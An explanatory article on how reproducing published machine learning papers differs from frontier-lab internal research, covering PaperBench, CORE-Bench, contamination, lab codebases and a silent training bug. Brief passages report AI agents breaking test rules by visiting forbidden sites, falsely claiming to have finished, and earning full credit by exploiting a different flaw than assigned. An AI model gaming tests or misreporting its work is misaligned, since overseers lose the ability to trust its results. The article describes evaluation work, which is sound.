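# Why reproducing public machine learning papers differs from running a frontier lab's internal experiments

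## What does each kind of work consist of?

Reproducing a machine learning paper means obtaining its published results again, either by rerunning the original code or by writing new code from the text. Scientists do this to check one another's work. In the last few years they have also used it to test AI systems, reasoning that a system that can redo AI research may be close to doing original research. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They run internal experiments on their own systems to decide how to build the next model, and usually don't publish them. The two kinds of work share most of their vocabulary and many skills, and can look alike to an observer, but they differ in how much other people have already decided before the work starts.

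### Training a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, a set of billions or more adjustable numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first stage, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. It repeats this with batch after batch, through trillions of tokens.

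"Better" here means a lower loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

The optimiser is the rule that turns this measurement into new weights. The simplest one is w ← w − ηg, where w is a weight, g is the gradient (how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises) and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Adam, the standard choice for years, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to adjust each weight's step based on its past gradients. Researchers often propose replacements for Adam, so the running example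 below is an optimiser.

A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In the later stages, called post-training, the lab shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Some of this is more imitation, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. The lab also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a grader scores the attempts. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether some code runs. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

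All this takes compute, the amount of calculation, measured in operations or chip-hours. Pretraining takes six operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb. A small model with one billion weights and 20 billion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or three and a half days on one chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. A frontier-scale run, the kind that produces a leading model, uses thousands to over a hundred thousand chips for weeks or months. The chips sit in a cluster, a network of machines that work on one job together. The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and normally of the optimiser's running averages, so that engineers can restart after a crash or return to an earlier point. A codebase is all the code an organisation maintains, which at a lab includes the code that trains models, tests them and serves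 them to customers.

### Six phases of AI research

Training is only one part of what the staff of a lab do all day. The most useful list of the rest is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which three researchers, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, published in June 2026. O\*NET is the database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its closest entry to a lab researcher begins with analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anyone in the building. So the three wrote a finer list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. In the wording of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which adopted the scheme, the phases are:

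- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status, decisions

Each phase splits further. "Run", for example, contains monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters healthy, and keeping the service that customers use stable. The three researchers also rated every task for how far current AI automates it:

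| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Marginal help, such as a lookup or polish on a write-up |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
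| 5 | Autonomous: works end to end with little or no human involvement |

The three people who made this task list call it a first draft. They drew the tasks from a literature review and their own brainstorming. They describe the ratings as quite subjective and asked readers to report mistakes and omissions. Epoch AI published the piece in a newsletter for its staff's more informal views, which do not necessarily represent the organisation's. The three also raise a more fundamental concern, that AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like a human research workflow, which a list of human tasks would not capture.

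The labs still adopted it within months. Anthropic built a much larger version from records of real work. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work logs, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 nodes. Claude, Anthropic's model, then studied how staff carried out each task, and separate copies of Claude assigned the ratings, so the figures are partly an AI's judgement of its own contribution. For August, 26% of the work was rated "leads" or above, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was rated "collaborates" or above, and none was rated "autonomous".

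Averages like these hide differences between kinds of work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that people might remain marginally involved in most work while AI already leads every task in one line of research. Success rates can also vary widely between tasks. In OpenAI's November estimates, which EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves) succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users.

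### One optimiser, two passes

Suppose a university group publishes a paper on a new optimiser. The group reports that the optimiser reaches the same loss as Adam in 25% fewer training steps on models of up to one billion weights.

Someone reproducing this paper has very little left to decide, because the question is already chosen and reviewers at a journal or conference have judged it worth asking. The text also gives most of the design, including the update rule, the models, the dataset, the learning rates and the comparison with Adam. It will have gaps, since papers often leave out details such as how the learning rate warms up or the numerical precision, and filling them takes skill and some guesswork. To build the experiment, the reproducer writes the new rule into a public training library and downloads a public dataset. Eight chips of the kind described above would train one of the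 paper's largest models overnight, and if the run crashes, the reproducer starts it again the next evening.

The reproducer then analyses the results, with the advantage of having published results to compare them with. If the new optimiser shows no saving at all, the reproducer first suspects their own code and can debug it against the published number. Papers can be wrong, and finding that out is one of the main reasons to reproduce them, but the reproducer still has a target. Communicating the outcome takes a short report that anyone can check against the original.

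Now a lab reads the same paper and wonders whether to use the optimiser in its next model.

Inside the lab, someone must first decide whether to run the optimiser test. It would take chips and people away from a new data mixture, a change to the architecture and other queued work, and the right choice may well be to leave the optimiser alone. Epoch AI's "decide" tasks, as Pistillo and colleagues list them, include which experiment to run next, whether to commit large compute to a project and what to ship to the main model. All three come up here, some more than once. Labs have also delegated this phase to AI agents the least. OpenAI found in its August 2026 data that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced, and wrote that people set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

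Designing the test is hard because the lab needs to know something the paper didn't test. The paper compared the new rule with Adam on small models. The lab needs to know whether the rule beats its own recipe, which its staff may have tuned for years, on its own data and architecture, at a size that nobody has yet trained. It can't test that directly, so it has to plan proxy experiments, which are small runs meant to predict a much larger one, and extrapolate from them with fitted curves known as scaling laws. The comparison also has to be fair. If the team spends a week tuning the learning rate for the new optimiser and reuses last year's setting for the old one, the experiment measures the effect of the extra tuning rather than the optimiser. The lab has to decide in advance how large a gain would justify switching.

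The first difficulty is implementing the optimiser. The reproducer's copy is a few hundred lines in its own file, but the lab's version has to fit into a codebase that spreads one model's weights across thousands of chips. Adam treats each weight separately, so each chip can update its own share. Some newer optimisers work on a whole matrix of weights at a time, so chips that hold different parts of the matrix must exchange data at every step, which may use up the time that the better optimiser saved. Adam's two running averages, at four bytes each, take up eight terabytes for a model with a trillion weights, so an optimiser that stores more or less than Adam changes how the engineers lay out everything else in memory. The lab's old checkpoints also contain Adam's averages, which the new optimiser may not use.

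The runs get larger in stages, and each stage costs more than the last. The lab wants to know how each optimiser would perform in the frontier-scale run, but it can't afford to make that run twice, once with each, so it chooses between them based on the smaller runs.

That evidence can be hard to interpret. Suppose the saving is 25% on the smallest proxy and 10% on the largest. The advantage may be fading with scale and will be gone at the scale that matters, the learning rate may be wrong for the larger model, or there may be a bug that only appears when the weights are split across many chips. All three would produce the same curve, and there is no published number to show which explanation is right. Even a clear improvement in loss doesn't show whether the model will be better after post-training, which other people will do later with methods they are still changing.

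Finally, communicating the results affects what the lab does next. The team must persuade whoever is in charge of the next run and warn colleagues whose settings depend on the old optimiser. The lab then decides whether to adopt the new optimiser, drop it or test it further, and further testing restarts the cycle. OpenAI similarly describes much of AI research as work aimed at getting an improvement into one of its core models, where a failure at any step can hold up the entire loop.

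### Rerunning, rebuilding and finding

The word "reproduce" covers two tasks of very different difficulty, and people sometimes stretch it to suggest a third.

Rerunning supplied code is the easiest kind of work. The optimiser's developers post their program and data, and someone else installs the right software versions, runs the program and checks that the numbers match. CORE-Bench is a public test of how well AI systems do this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later, meaning that the best systems now score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Anthropic calls reproduction a prerequisite for original research. That seems right, though many people who can follow the instructions for an experiment couldn't design one.

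Rebuilding a result from the text, the task in OpenAI's PaperBench test, means writing the optimiser and the experiments anew without looking at the original code. This takes engineering and understanding, since whoever does it must choose how to fill every gap in the description. Labs also do this work. The lab in the example would sensibly start by rebuilding the paper's small experiment to see whether the saving appears at all, so reproduction is one early part of the internal work, and an AI system that does it well saves the lab significant time.

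When the goal is a new result, no answer exists yet. Such projects differ most in who picks the question. In an April 2026 project that Anthropic describes, agents running on Claude studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of compute. This goes well beyond reproduction, but the agents did only the middle phases of the optimiser example. People had already done the first by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric, and the question of scale remained open because the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. In mid-2026, Anthropic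 judged that, in general, Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps persisted in choosing goals.

### Why the difference matters

If AI systems come to do most AI research, progress could speed up a great deal, and people could find it harder to understand or control the results. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes some observers who expect full automation and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Governments would like to know early which view is right. Pistillo and colleagues argue that officials cannot draw up contingency plans or containment protocols for a process they cannot see, and note that a California state agency has recommended requiring labs to report automation levels. At present,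 each lab decides what to disclose and when, and uses its own measures.

Reproduction is an attractive warning sign, and a reasonable thing to measure, because anyone can test it. The papers are public, the answers are known, the compute is affordable, and an outsider needs only access to the lab's model. But the lab deciding on its optimiser had neither the published answer nor the small budget that makes this test practical when it came to the run that counted.

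Looking inside the labs would be more direct, but it has proved hard even for invited evaluators. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with its staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

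## What do paper-reproduction tests measure, and how well do AI systems score?

PaperBench, which tests rebuilding, and CORE-Bench, which tests rerunning, are the best-known public tests of whether AI systems can reproduce research papers.

### How PaperBench works

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test built at OpenAI, uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest conferences. All 20 were Orals or Spotlights, the small share of accepted papers that the conference singles out, and their topics range from reinforcement learning to methods for adapting language models. The team estimates that a human expert would need at least several days to reproduce each one.

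The agent receives the paper, some clarifications from its authors and a computer with internet access. It must write all the code itself, including a script that runs every experiment from start to finish. It may look things up and download datasets, but not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The team searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, found 10 violations in 646 runs and scored those runs zero.

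When the agent finishes, the evaluators copy its files to a clean machine and run the script there. This helps them catch an agent that has typed the paper's numbers into a results file. A separate language model, the judge, then grades the code, logs and output against a rubric the agent has never seen.

The rules set no limit on time or compute. In the main experiments, each agent had 12 hours, a single A10 (a modest data-centre chip from Nvidia) and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models. Each agent's final script could also run for up to 12 hours, but the scripts ran for only five and a half minutes on average, so most can't have done much training.

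### How a rubric turns into a score

A PaperBench rubric is a tree. At the top is the reproduction of the whole paper. Below it are the paper's main contributions, which split into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves, which come in three kinds:

- Code development: the source code appears to implement something correctly
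- Execution: the script actually ran a particular experiment
- Result match: the output shows the same finding as the paper

Each rubric took several weeks to write, and one of the paper's authors helped draft and check it. Every item is weighted by importance. The judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0, and every item higher up gets the weighted average of the items directly below it, Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ, where sᵢ and wᵢ are the score and weight of each item below.

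A small rubric for the optimiser paper in the running example might look like this, with one agent's marks in the last column:

| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Kind | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (3) | The code contains the new update rule (2) | Code development | 1 |
| Method (3) | The learning rate warms up as the paper describes (1) | Code development | 0 |
| Experiments (2) | The script trains the models with Adam (1) | Execution | 1 |
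| Experiments (2) | The script trains the models with the new optimiser (1) | Execution | 0 |
| Finding (3) | The new optimiser reaches Adam's loss in about 25% fewer steps (1) | Result match | 0 |

The method branch scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 2/3, the experiments branch scores 1/2, and the finding scores 0. The attempt scores (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 + 3 × 0) / 8 = 3/8, or 37.5%, although the agent never trained a model with the new optimiser. An agent that wrote the same code but omitted the script would still score 25%.

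An agent can earn a good deal of credit on PaperBench without confirming any of a paper's claims, so an average score of 40% doesn't mean that it reproduced 40% of the papers. Of the 8,316 rubric leaves, 3,674 concern code, 4,076 concern execution and only 566 concern results. The leaves are weighted, so these counts aren't shares of the score. The team chose to give credit for code and execution because grading results alone would have made an agent that got most of the way look no better than one that did nothing.

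The judge is another source of error. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the team used OpenAI's o3-mini model as the judge, at about $66 per attempt. To check it, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the marks. The judge's F1 score was 0.83. F1 combines the fraction of leaves passed by the judge that deserved to pass with the fraction of deserving leaves that the judge passed. A perfect judge scores 1, and random marking scored 0.49. The judge disagreed with the human graders on about one leaf in six. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but a judge that consistently passed too many leaves would raise every score.

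### How models and people scored in 2025

The first published scores are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the main experiment, 21.0% over the 20 papers. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored under 10%. Most of the models often stopped early, claiming either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve.

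The team then changed the scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and prompts it at each step. They removed the option to stop early and instructed the model to take one small step at a time. With this change, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%, reversing their ranking and showing that a PaperBench score depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

For a human comparison, the team recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Working part-time, they made three attempts at each of four papers, and only the best attempt at each paper continued after a week. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. On the three papers where the best attempt reached 48 hours of work, those attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. The model led at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours.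 Starace and colleagues concluded that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but couldn't work out how to improve it.

Good work can score well below 100%. Skilled people who each had more than a working week scored under 50%, and the team expected that even the original authors' code would fall short of a perfect score, because it was often incomplete or had bugs. The human score is the best of three attempts, so it is somewhat higher than a typical attempt would get.

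### The latest PaperBench scores

Later PaperBench scores are hard to compare with these, partly because a high score may come from a cheaper version of the test in which nobody runs the code. Running o1 on all 20 papers in the full test cost about $8,000 in 2025, before grading, so the team also released PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge only reads the code. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test, and its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (r = 0.48). Other researchers have used Code-Dev. The experiments in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for instance, covered a small subset of it and gave agents at most one hour.

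OpenAI used a subset called PaperBench-10 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The subset consists of ten papers that each need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. OpenAI reported results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and for GPT-5.2-Codex that December, in *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). It plotted the December score but didn't state it in the text, and wrote only that the model had beaten GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and set a new high among OpenAI's models.

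OpenAI dropped PaperBench from its system cards in 2026. In February, it tested GPT-5.3-Codex for self-improvement with only two tests, both built from its own engineering work. In March, it added a test based on data science competitions for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In July, with GPT-5.6, it replaced most of these tests with what it described as more realistic, end-to-end tasks. It said that one older test was becoming saturated and that another contained problems with no solution under the test conditions, but it did not say why it had dropped PaperBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has the same new set of tasks, which includes finding bugs in OpenAI's own experiments and speeding up the training of a small model.

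The December 2025 result therefore comes from a model several generations older than GPT-6 Astra. Agents have improved so much since then that the 2025 scores are poor evidence of what agents can't do now.

### CORE-Bench and its saturation

CORE-Bench is easier because it supplies each paper's code and data. The agent gets the code running and answers questions about the results. The papers come from computer science, social science and medicine. The test's three levels range from interpreting results to full reproduction, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

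Getting someone else's research code to run can be tedious. The code may need an old version of a library that conflicts with another library, or it may depend on a file from a website that has since closed. An agent has to read the error message, guess the cause, change something and try again, sometimes many times.

The best agents first scored about 20% on CORE-Bench, but in December 2025 the researchers who built the test declared it solved. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) describes how the score jumped within a week. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and it scored 78%. The run cost about $87, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page.

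Carlini also noticed that some of the remaining failures were grading errors. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so even a tiny decimal difference counted as wrong. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. The team checked these cases by hand, marked eight more answers correct and removed one task whose dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%, with two tasks failed.

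Nobody noticed most of these errors while agents were scoring 20%, because weak agents rarely got far enough to run into them. Kapoor concluded that automatic grading works for roughly the first 80% of a test like this, and people have to check the rest. A plateau below 100% might therefore come from a flawed answer key.

The saturated test is narrower than reproduction in general. The team kept only papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes and asked for particular results rather than everything in each paper. Kapoor acknowledged that real attempts at reproduction might be harder for both reasons.

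### Measuring how well the rebuilt model works

PaperBench checks a list of requirements and CORE-Bench checks answers to questions, so neither directly measures how well a rebuilt system performs. ReproBAIT, a newer test from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, does this for biological AI models. Agents independently reproduce the models from published papers, and the score is the share of the published performance that their versions reach. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests had scored 83%, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks.

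This is closer to how a lab would judge an implementation, since tidy code earns nothing if the resulting model performs badly. But there are only six tasks, and the published performance still gives the agent a target.

### Why the tests are worth having

The best argument for these tests is that outsiders can help correct them, as Carlini did with CORE-Bench. He didn't work on the test, but he ran it, got a different answer and showed its makers where they had gone wrong. Nobody outside a lab can do that with the lab's own figures on how much of its research AI performs. Public tests also let people compare models from different companies on the same papers, and PaperBench grades each attempt through hundreds of separate judgements that a sceptic can inspect.

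Reproducing a paper takes real engineering of a kind that labs also need. An agent that couldn't do it with a clear description of the method would be unlikely to manage without one, so the low scores of early 2025 were informative. Starace and colleagues wrote that a model that scored well would have a "non-trivial capacity" for open-ended research tasks, but that the test didn't capture every aspect of real research.

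Reproducing papers is also useful in itself. Kapoor's team hopes to have agents check papers at a large scale, which would show how reliable results are in different fields. Few people have time to do that by hand.

### What the test gives the solver

The agent in PaperBench has the same advantages as the reproducer in the optimiser example, and the way the team built the test added to them:

- A question worth asking. The conference had already singled the paper out.
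- A method known to work. The authors had already tried it, and the team dropped papers with too little detail to follow.
- A target number. The agent doesn't see the rubric, but it does see the paper's results.
- A feasible budget. The team excluded papers whose experiments needed more than one machine.
- A grader. Engineers and an author had spent weeks deciding what would count as success.

An agent with one A10 and 12 hours couldn't repeat the optimiser paper's largest experiments. Nvidia advertises a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second for the A10. At that speed, training a single billion-weight model from the paper, which needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, would take 11 days. The paper could still pass the team's hardware filter, because eight chips fit in one machine. We can learn little from the test about work that needs more than one machine.

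The team also excluded papers that relied on closed models such as GPT-4 or needed new data from human participants. It dropped papers if at least three quarters of the authors had affiliations that made cooperation unlikely, for example because of the constraints of working with commercial labs. It then wrote to 42 authors, and 20 agreed to take part. These filters are sensible for a test that many people can run, but they remove much of what resembles a frontier lab's work, including many of the papers that such labs publish.

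### Published papers are mostly the attempts that worked

Researchers seldom write up the many ideas they try that fail, and journals and conferences are less likely to accept papers about them. A test that draws on published papers therefore contains mostly ideas that worked, while a lab also has to deal with its ideas that fail.

This changes what a disappointing result means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of published methods work but only 10% of a lab's new ideas do, and that 30% of first implementations have a bug that hides any improvement.

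Out of 100 attempts to reproduce published methods, 37 will show no improvement. Thirty of those have a bug, and in the other 7 the code is correct but the method doesn't work. In 27 of the 37, the method is good and only the code is at fault, so a reproducer who sees no improvement should keep debugging.

Out of 100 attempts at new ideas in the lab, 93 will show no improvement, even though 3 of those 93 ideas are good. Checking all 93 carefully would take a lot of time to find only 3 good ideas, but if the lab checks none of them, it loses 3 of its 10 good ideas. Someone has to guess which failures deserve a second look, and a reproduction test gives an agent hardly any practice at that.

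The scoring can even favour an agent that assumes every method works. That assumption would be right for 90% of the published papers in this example but wrong for 90% of the lab's ideas. And since a result-match leaf in PaperBench requires evidence of the paper's finding, an agent that correctly showed the finding to be false could lose the marks. The CORE-Bench team explicitly selected for reproducible papers by running each paper's code beforehand to make sure the task was possible.

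### Contamination

The answers to a public test may also end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Nearly all PaperBench papers have their authors' code online, and the rubrics are also public. The ban on visiting the authors' websites doesn't help if the model learned the code in training.

Starace and colleagues thought this had probably not affected the models they tested, because the papers were so recent, but they warned that it might affect later models. The papers are from 2024, and the developers of current models have had two more years to collect training data. Remembering the authors' code wouldn't earn an agent a perfect score, since that code often covers only part of the paper and lacks the required script. It would still make the hardest part much easier, and an evaluator who sees only the finished program can't easily tell whether the agent worked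 a method out or remembered it.

In one security test described in the GPT-6 Astra card, the model had to exploit a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It had the flaw's description and the code that fixed it, but failed. It then recalled a different flaw in the same software, exploited it and got full credit. OpenAI concluded that contamination might have inflated the model's perfect score on the test, and built a second version from flaws first made public after the model's training data ended.

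CORE-Bench is less exposed to this problem because the agent is given the code, although a model that had memorized a paper's results might answer some questions without running anything. Its makers have a second set of papers whose titles they haven't disclosed, and they decided to start using it once an agent passed 80%. OpenAI also keeps some PaperBench papers private for its own use. Writing new tasks from recent papers would be a more general solution, but each rubric takes several weeks, so a new set of 20 papers could be out of date soon after it was finished.

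## What do private code and infrastructure add?

A model may have memorised the code behind a public paper, but it can't have learned a frontier lab's private code unless the lab trained it on that code. Without that training, the code is about as unfamiliar to the model as it is to a new employee. Much of the lab's software is written for its own clusters and data, so experience with public code only partly prepares a model to work with it.

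### Inside a lab's codebase

An agent taking PaperBench starts with an empty folder, and nobody else edits its files. A lab researcher adds to code that many colleagues have written over several years and are still changing. Such a codebase can run to millions of lines. Reading one million lines at one line per second would take about 35 eight-hour days, so researchers learn the parts they need and ask colleagues about the rest.

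Suppose a lab researcher has written the new optimiser from the running example and wants to compare it with Adam. The researcher describes the run in a configuration file, which names the optimiser, the model and the data but leaves hundreds of other settings at defaults that other teams chose. The researcher then submits the file to the job scheduler, a program that divides the cluster's chips among everyone's jobs. The scheduler may pause the run to make room for something urgent and resume it the next morning from a checkpoint. Separate evaluation software runs a set of tests on each new checkpoint and posts the scores where the team can see them.

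Any of these systems can spoil the comparison without producing an error message. The checkpoint code might save the two running averages that Adam uses but omit a third that the new optimiser keeps. The run would then lose that average at every pause and train slightly worse for a while afterwards. Or a colleague might change a default setting on Wednesday, so that Tuesday's run with Adam and Thursday's run with the new optimiser differ in that setting as well as in the optimiser.

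The shared code also saves a lot of work because it already handles spreading a model over many chips, restarting after a crash and keeping records. A PaperBench agent would have to write the code for all of this itself. A routine experiment at a lab may need only a few changed lines in a configuration file, which is easier than anything in PaperBench. Experiments are harder when they need something the system's builders didn't foresee, as those with new optimisers often do.

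### The data pipeline

Frontier labs prepare their own training data, using large software systems to turn raw text into training batches. They don't publish these systems, but Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government laboratory with some of the world's largest supercomputers, teaches the main steps in its training slides.

The pipeline first splits the text into tokens and stores them in fixed-size files called shards. Changing the tokeniser, the program that splits the text, later makes every shard out of date. Argonne warns that redoing two trillion tokens could use up a project's whole allocation of computer time. Engineers also have to decide early how to pack short documents into the fixed lengths that the model takes as input, because the packing changes the loss.

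The pipeline then has to blend text from different sources so that every batch contains the intended proportions. Joining the sources end to end would be simpler, but the model would tend to forget the early ones, and their order would be another setting to tune. Instead, the blending software builds an index beforehand that determines which text goes where. Building the index for two trillion tokens took about an hour in a single process and about two minutes after the engineers split the work across many processes.

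Argonne's rule is that the same random seed, shards and mixture weights must give the same batch in every run. (A random seed is the number that determines the sequence a program's random number generator produces.) Comparing two optimisers depends on this rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a loss of 1.0 on computer code, which is fairly predictable, and 2.5 on web pages. If code makes up 20% of the data, the overall loss is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.20. If a colleague raises the share of code to 25%, the loss drops to about 2.13, although the model is no better at predicting either. A researcher who switched optimisers at the same time could easily credit the new one with the improvement.

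Argonne also mentions a "fork tax". A fork is a modified copy of a program, and many organisations start from a public training library and adapt it. The more they change, the harder it is to bring in later fixes from the original. A fork can also mislead an AI model trained on the public version, because functions may keep their names but behave differently.

### Bugs that let training continue

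A training program can contain a serious mistake and still show a steadily falling loss, because the optimiser adjusts the weights to do as well as they can with the mistake in place. The resulting model works, but not as well as it should. This is harder to notice than a crash or a broken button in ordinary software, because nobody knows how well the model should have performed.

Such a bug could produce the shrinking advantage in the optimiser example. Suppose that, without the bug, Adam needs 100 steps and the new optimiser needs 75 on both small and large proxies. If the bug appears only when the weights are split across chips, and it makes the new optimiser take 20% more steps, the new optimiser will need 90 steps on the largest proxy. The saving falls from 25% to 10%, and the lab may drop a good idea.

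Reading the code may not help much in finding silent bugs, since each line can look reasonable. Engineers usually find them by running the same training in two ways that should give the same result and investigating if the results differ. But they can't test every component this way, so somebody has to suspect a particular one first.

### How Hugging Face lost a trillion tokens

The best public account of a silent bug comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In 2025 it trained a model with three billion weights on 11 trillion tokens (*SmolLM3*, 2025). It later recounted the training run, including the late-night debugging, in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025).

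The team had already fixed one fault in the data pipeline by replacing the program that fed data to the model. That program was building an index that grew with the number of training steps, so training kept slowing down even after the team moved the data to faster local storage. The team could at least notice this bug, because they were monitoring training speed.

The next problem didn't affect the training speed, and the loss curve looked normal. But after about a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse on tests than the team's previous model, SmolLM2, had at the same point in its training. SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion weights, so the larger SmolLM3 should have been ahead.

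The team had already tested most of the many changes between SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 in smaller experiments. The remaining possible cause was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several chips. SmolLM3 needed it, but SmolLM2 had been small enough to train without it. The team therefore trained a model of SmolLM2's size with SmolLM3's settings twice, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The two runs should have matched, but the one with tensor parallelism had a higher loss and did worse on the tests.

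They then looked at the weights and found that the cause was a mistake in the random seeds. Before training starts, each chip fills its share of a layer with random numbers. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), every chip in a group was using the same seed, so the chips all generated the same numbers.

A simplified layer shows why this matters. Suppose that two chips each hold half of it. Chip 1 has the weights A₁ and B₁, chip 2 has A₂ and B₂, x is the input and f is a fixed function that the layer applies in the middle. The layer's output is

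f(xA₁)B₁ + f(xA₂)B₂

If both chips start from the same seed, A₁ = A₂ and B₁ = B₂, so the output is 2f(xA₁)B₁ and the second half of the layer duplicates the first. Training doesn't fix this, because both halves affect the output in the same way and so have the same gradients. The rule w ← w − ηg then changes them by the same amount at every step. A layer with 1,000 internal units would behave like one with 500. In a real model, small rounding differences between chips may gradually make the copies differ, so the damage can be milder. SmolLM3 did keep improving, which is why the bug was so hard to see.

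The team fixed this by adding each chip's position in its group to the seed. With a seed of 42, for example, the first chip would use 42 and the second 43. The team repeated the small comparison, found that the two versions now matched, and restarted the whole run from the beginning. The discarded training had taken about 1.8 × 10²² operations, or 520 days of work for one chip of the kind described earlier.

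Almost any coding agent could write that repair if someone told it what was wrong. Noticing the problem was the hard part, and the team did so because they had kept test results from an earlier model, SmolLM2, at the same stage of training. If SmolLM2 had been trained with the same faulty code, both models would have underperformed, and comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

Splitting a model across chips can also change its results, even if nobody has made an obvious mistake. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In bfloat16, a low-precision format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258. Chips that each compute part of a sum may add the numbers in a different order than a single chip would.

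These differences are usually harmless, but reinforcement learning can be sensitive to them. Labs commonly use one program to generate a model's answers quickly and another to update its weights, and the two should agree on how likely the model was to produce each token. NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* reports severe spikes in disagreement when engineers switched on tensor parallelism while post-training a small open model. NVIDIA warns that even minor deviations can grow over successive updates and distort the training. Someone who sees only the final model might wrongly attribute the problem to the reward or the data.

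### Tests built from OpenAI's own work

Paper-reproduction tests contain few bugs of this kind, so OpenAI has built tests from problems its own staff have run into. In the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, the model has to find and fix 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days. The test also includes six tasks based on alignment auditing, in which the model must rediscover bad behaviour or a faulty training environment from a real experiment without being told what to look for.

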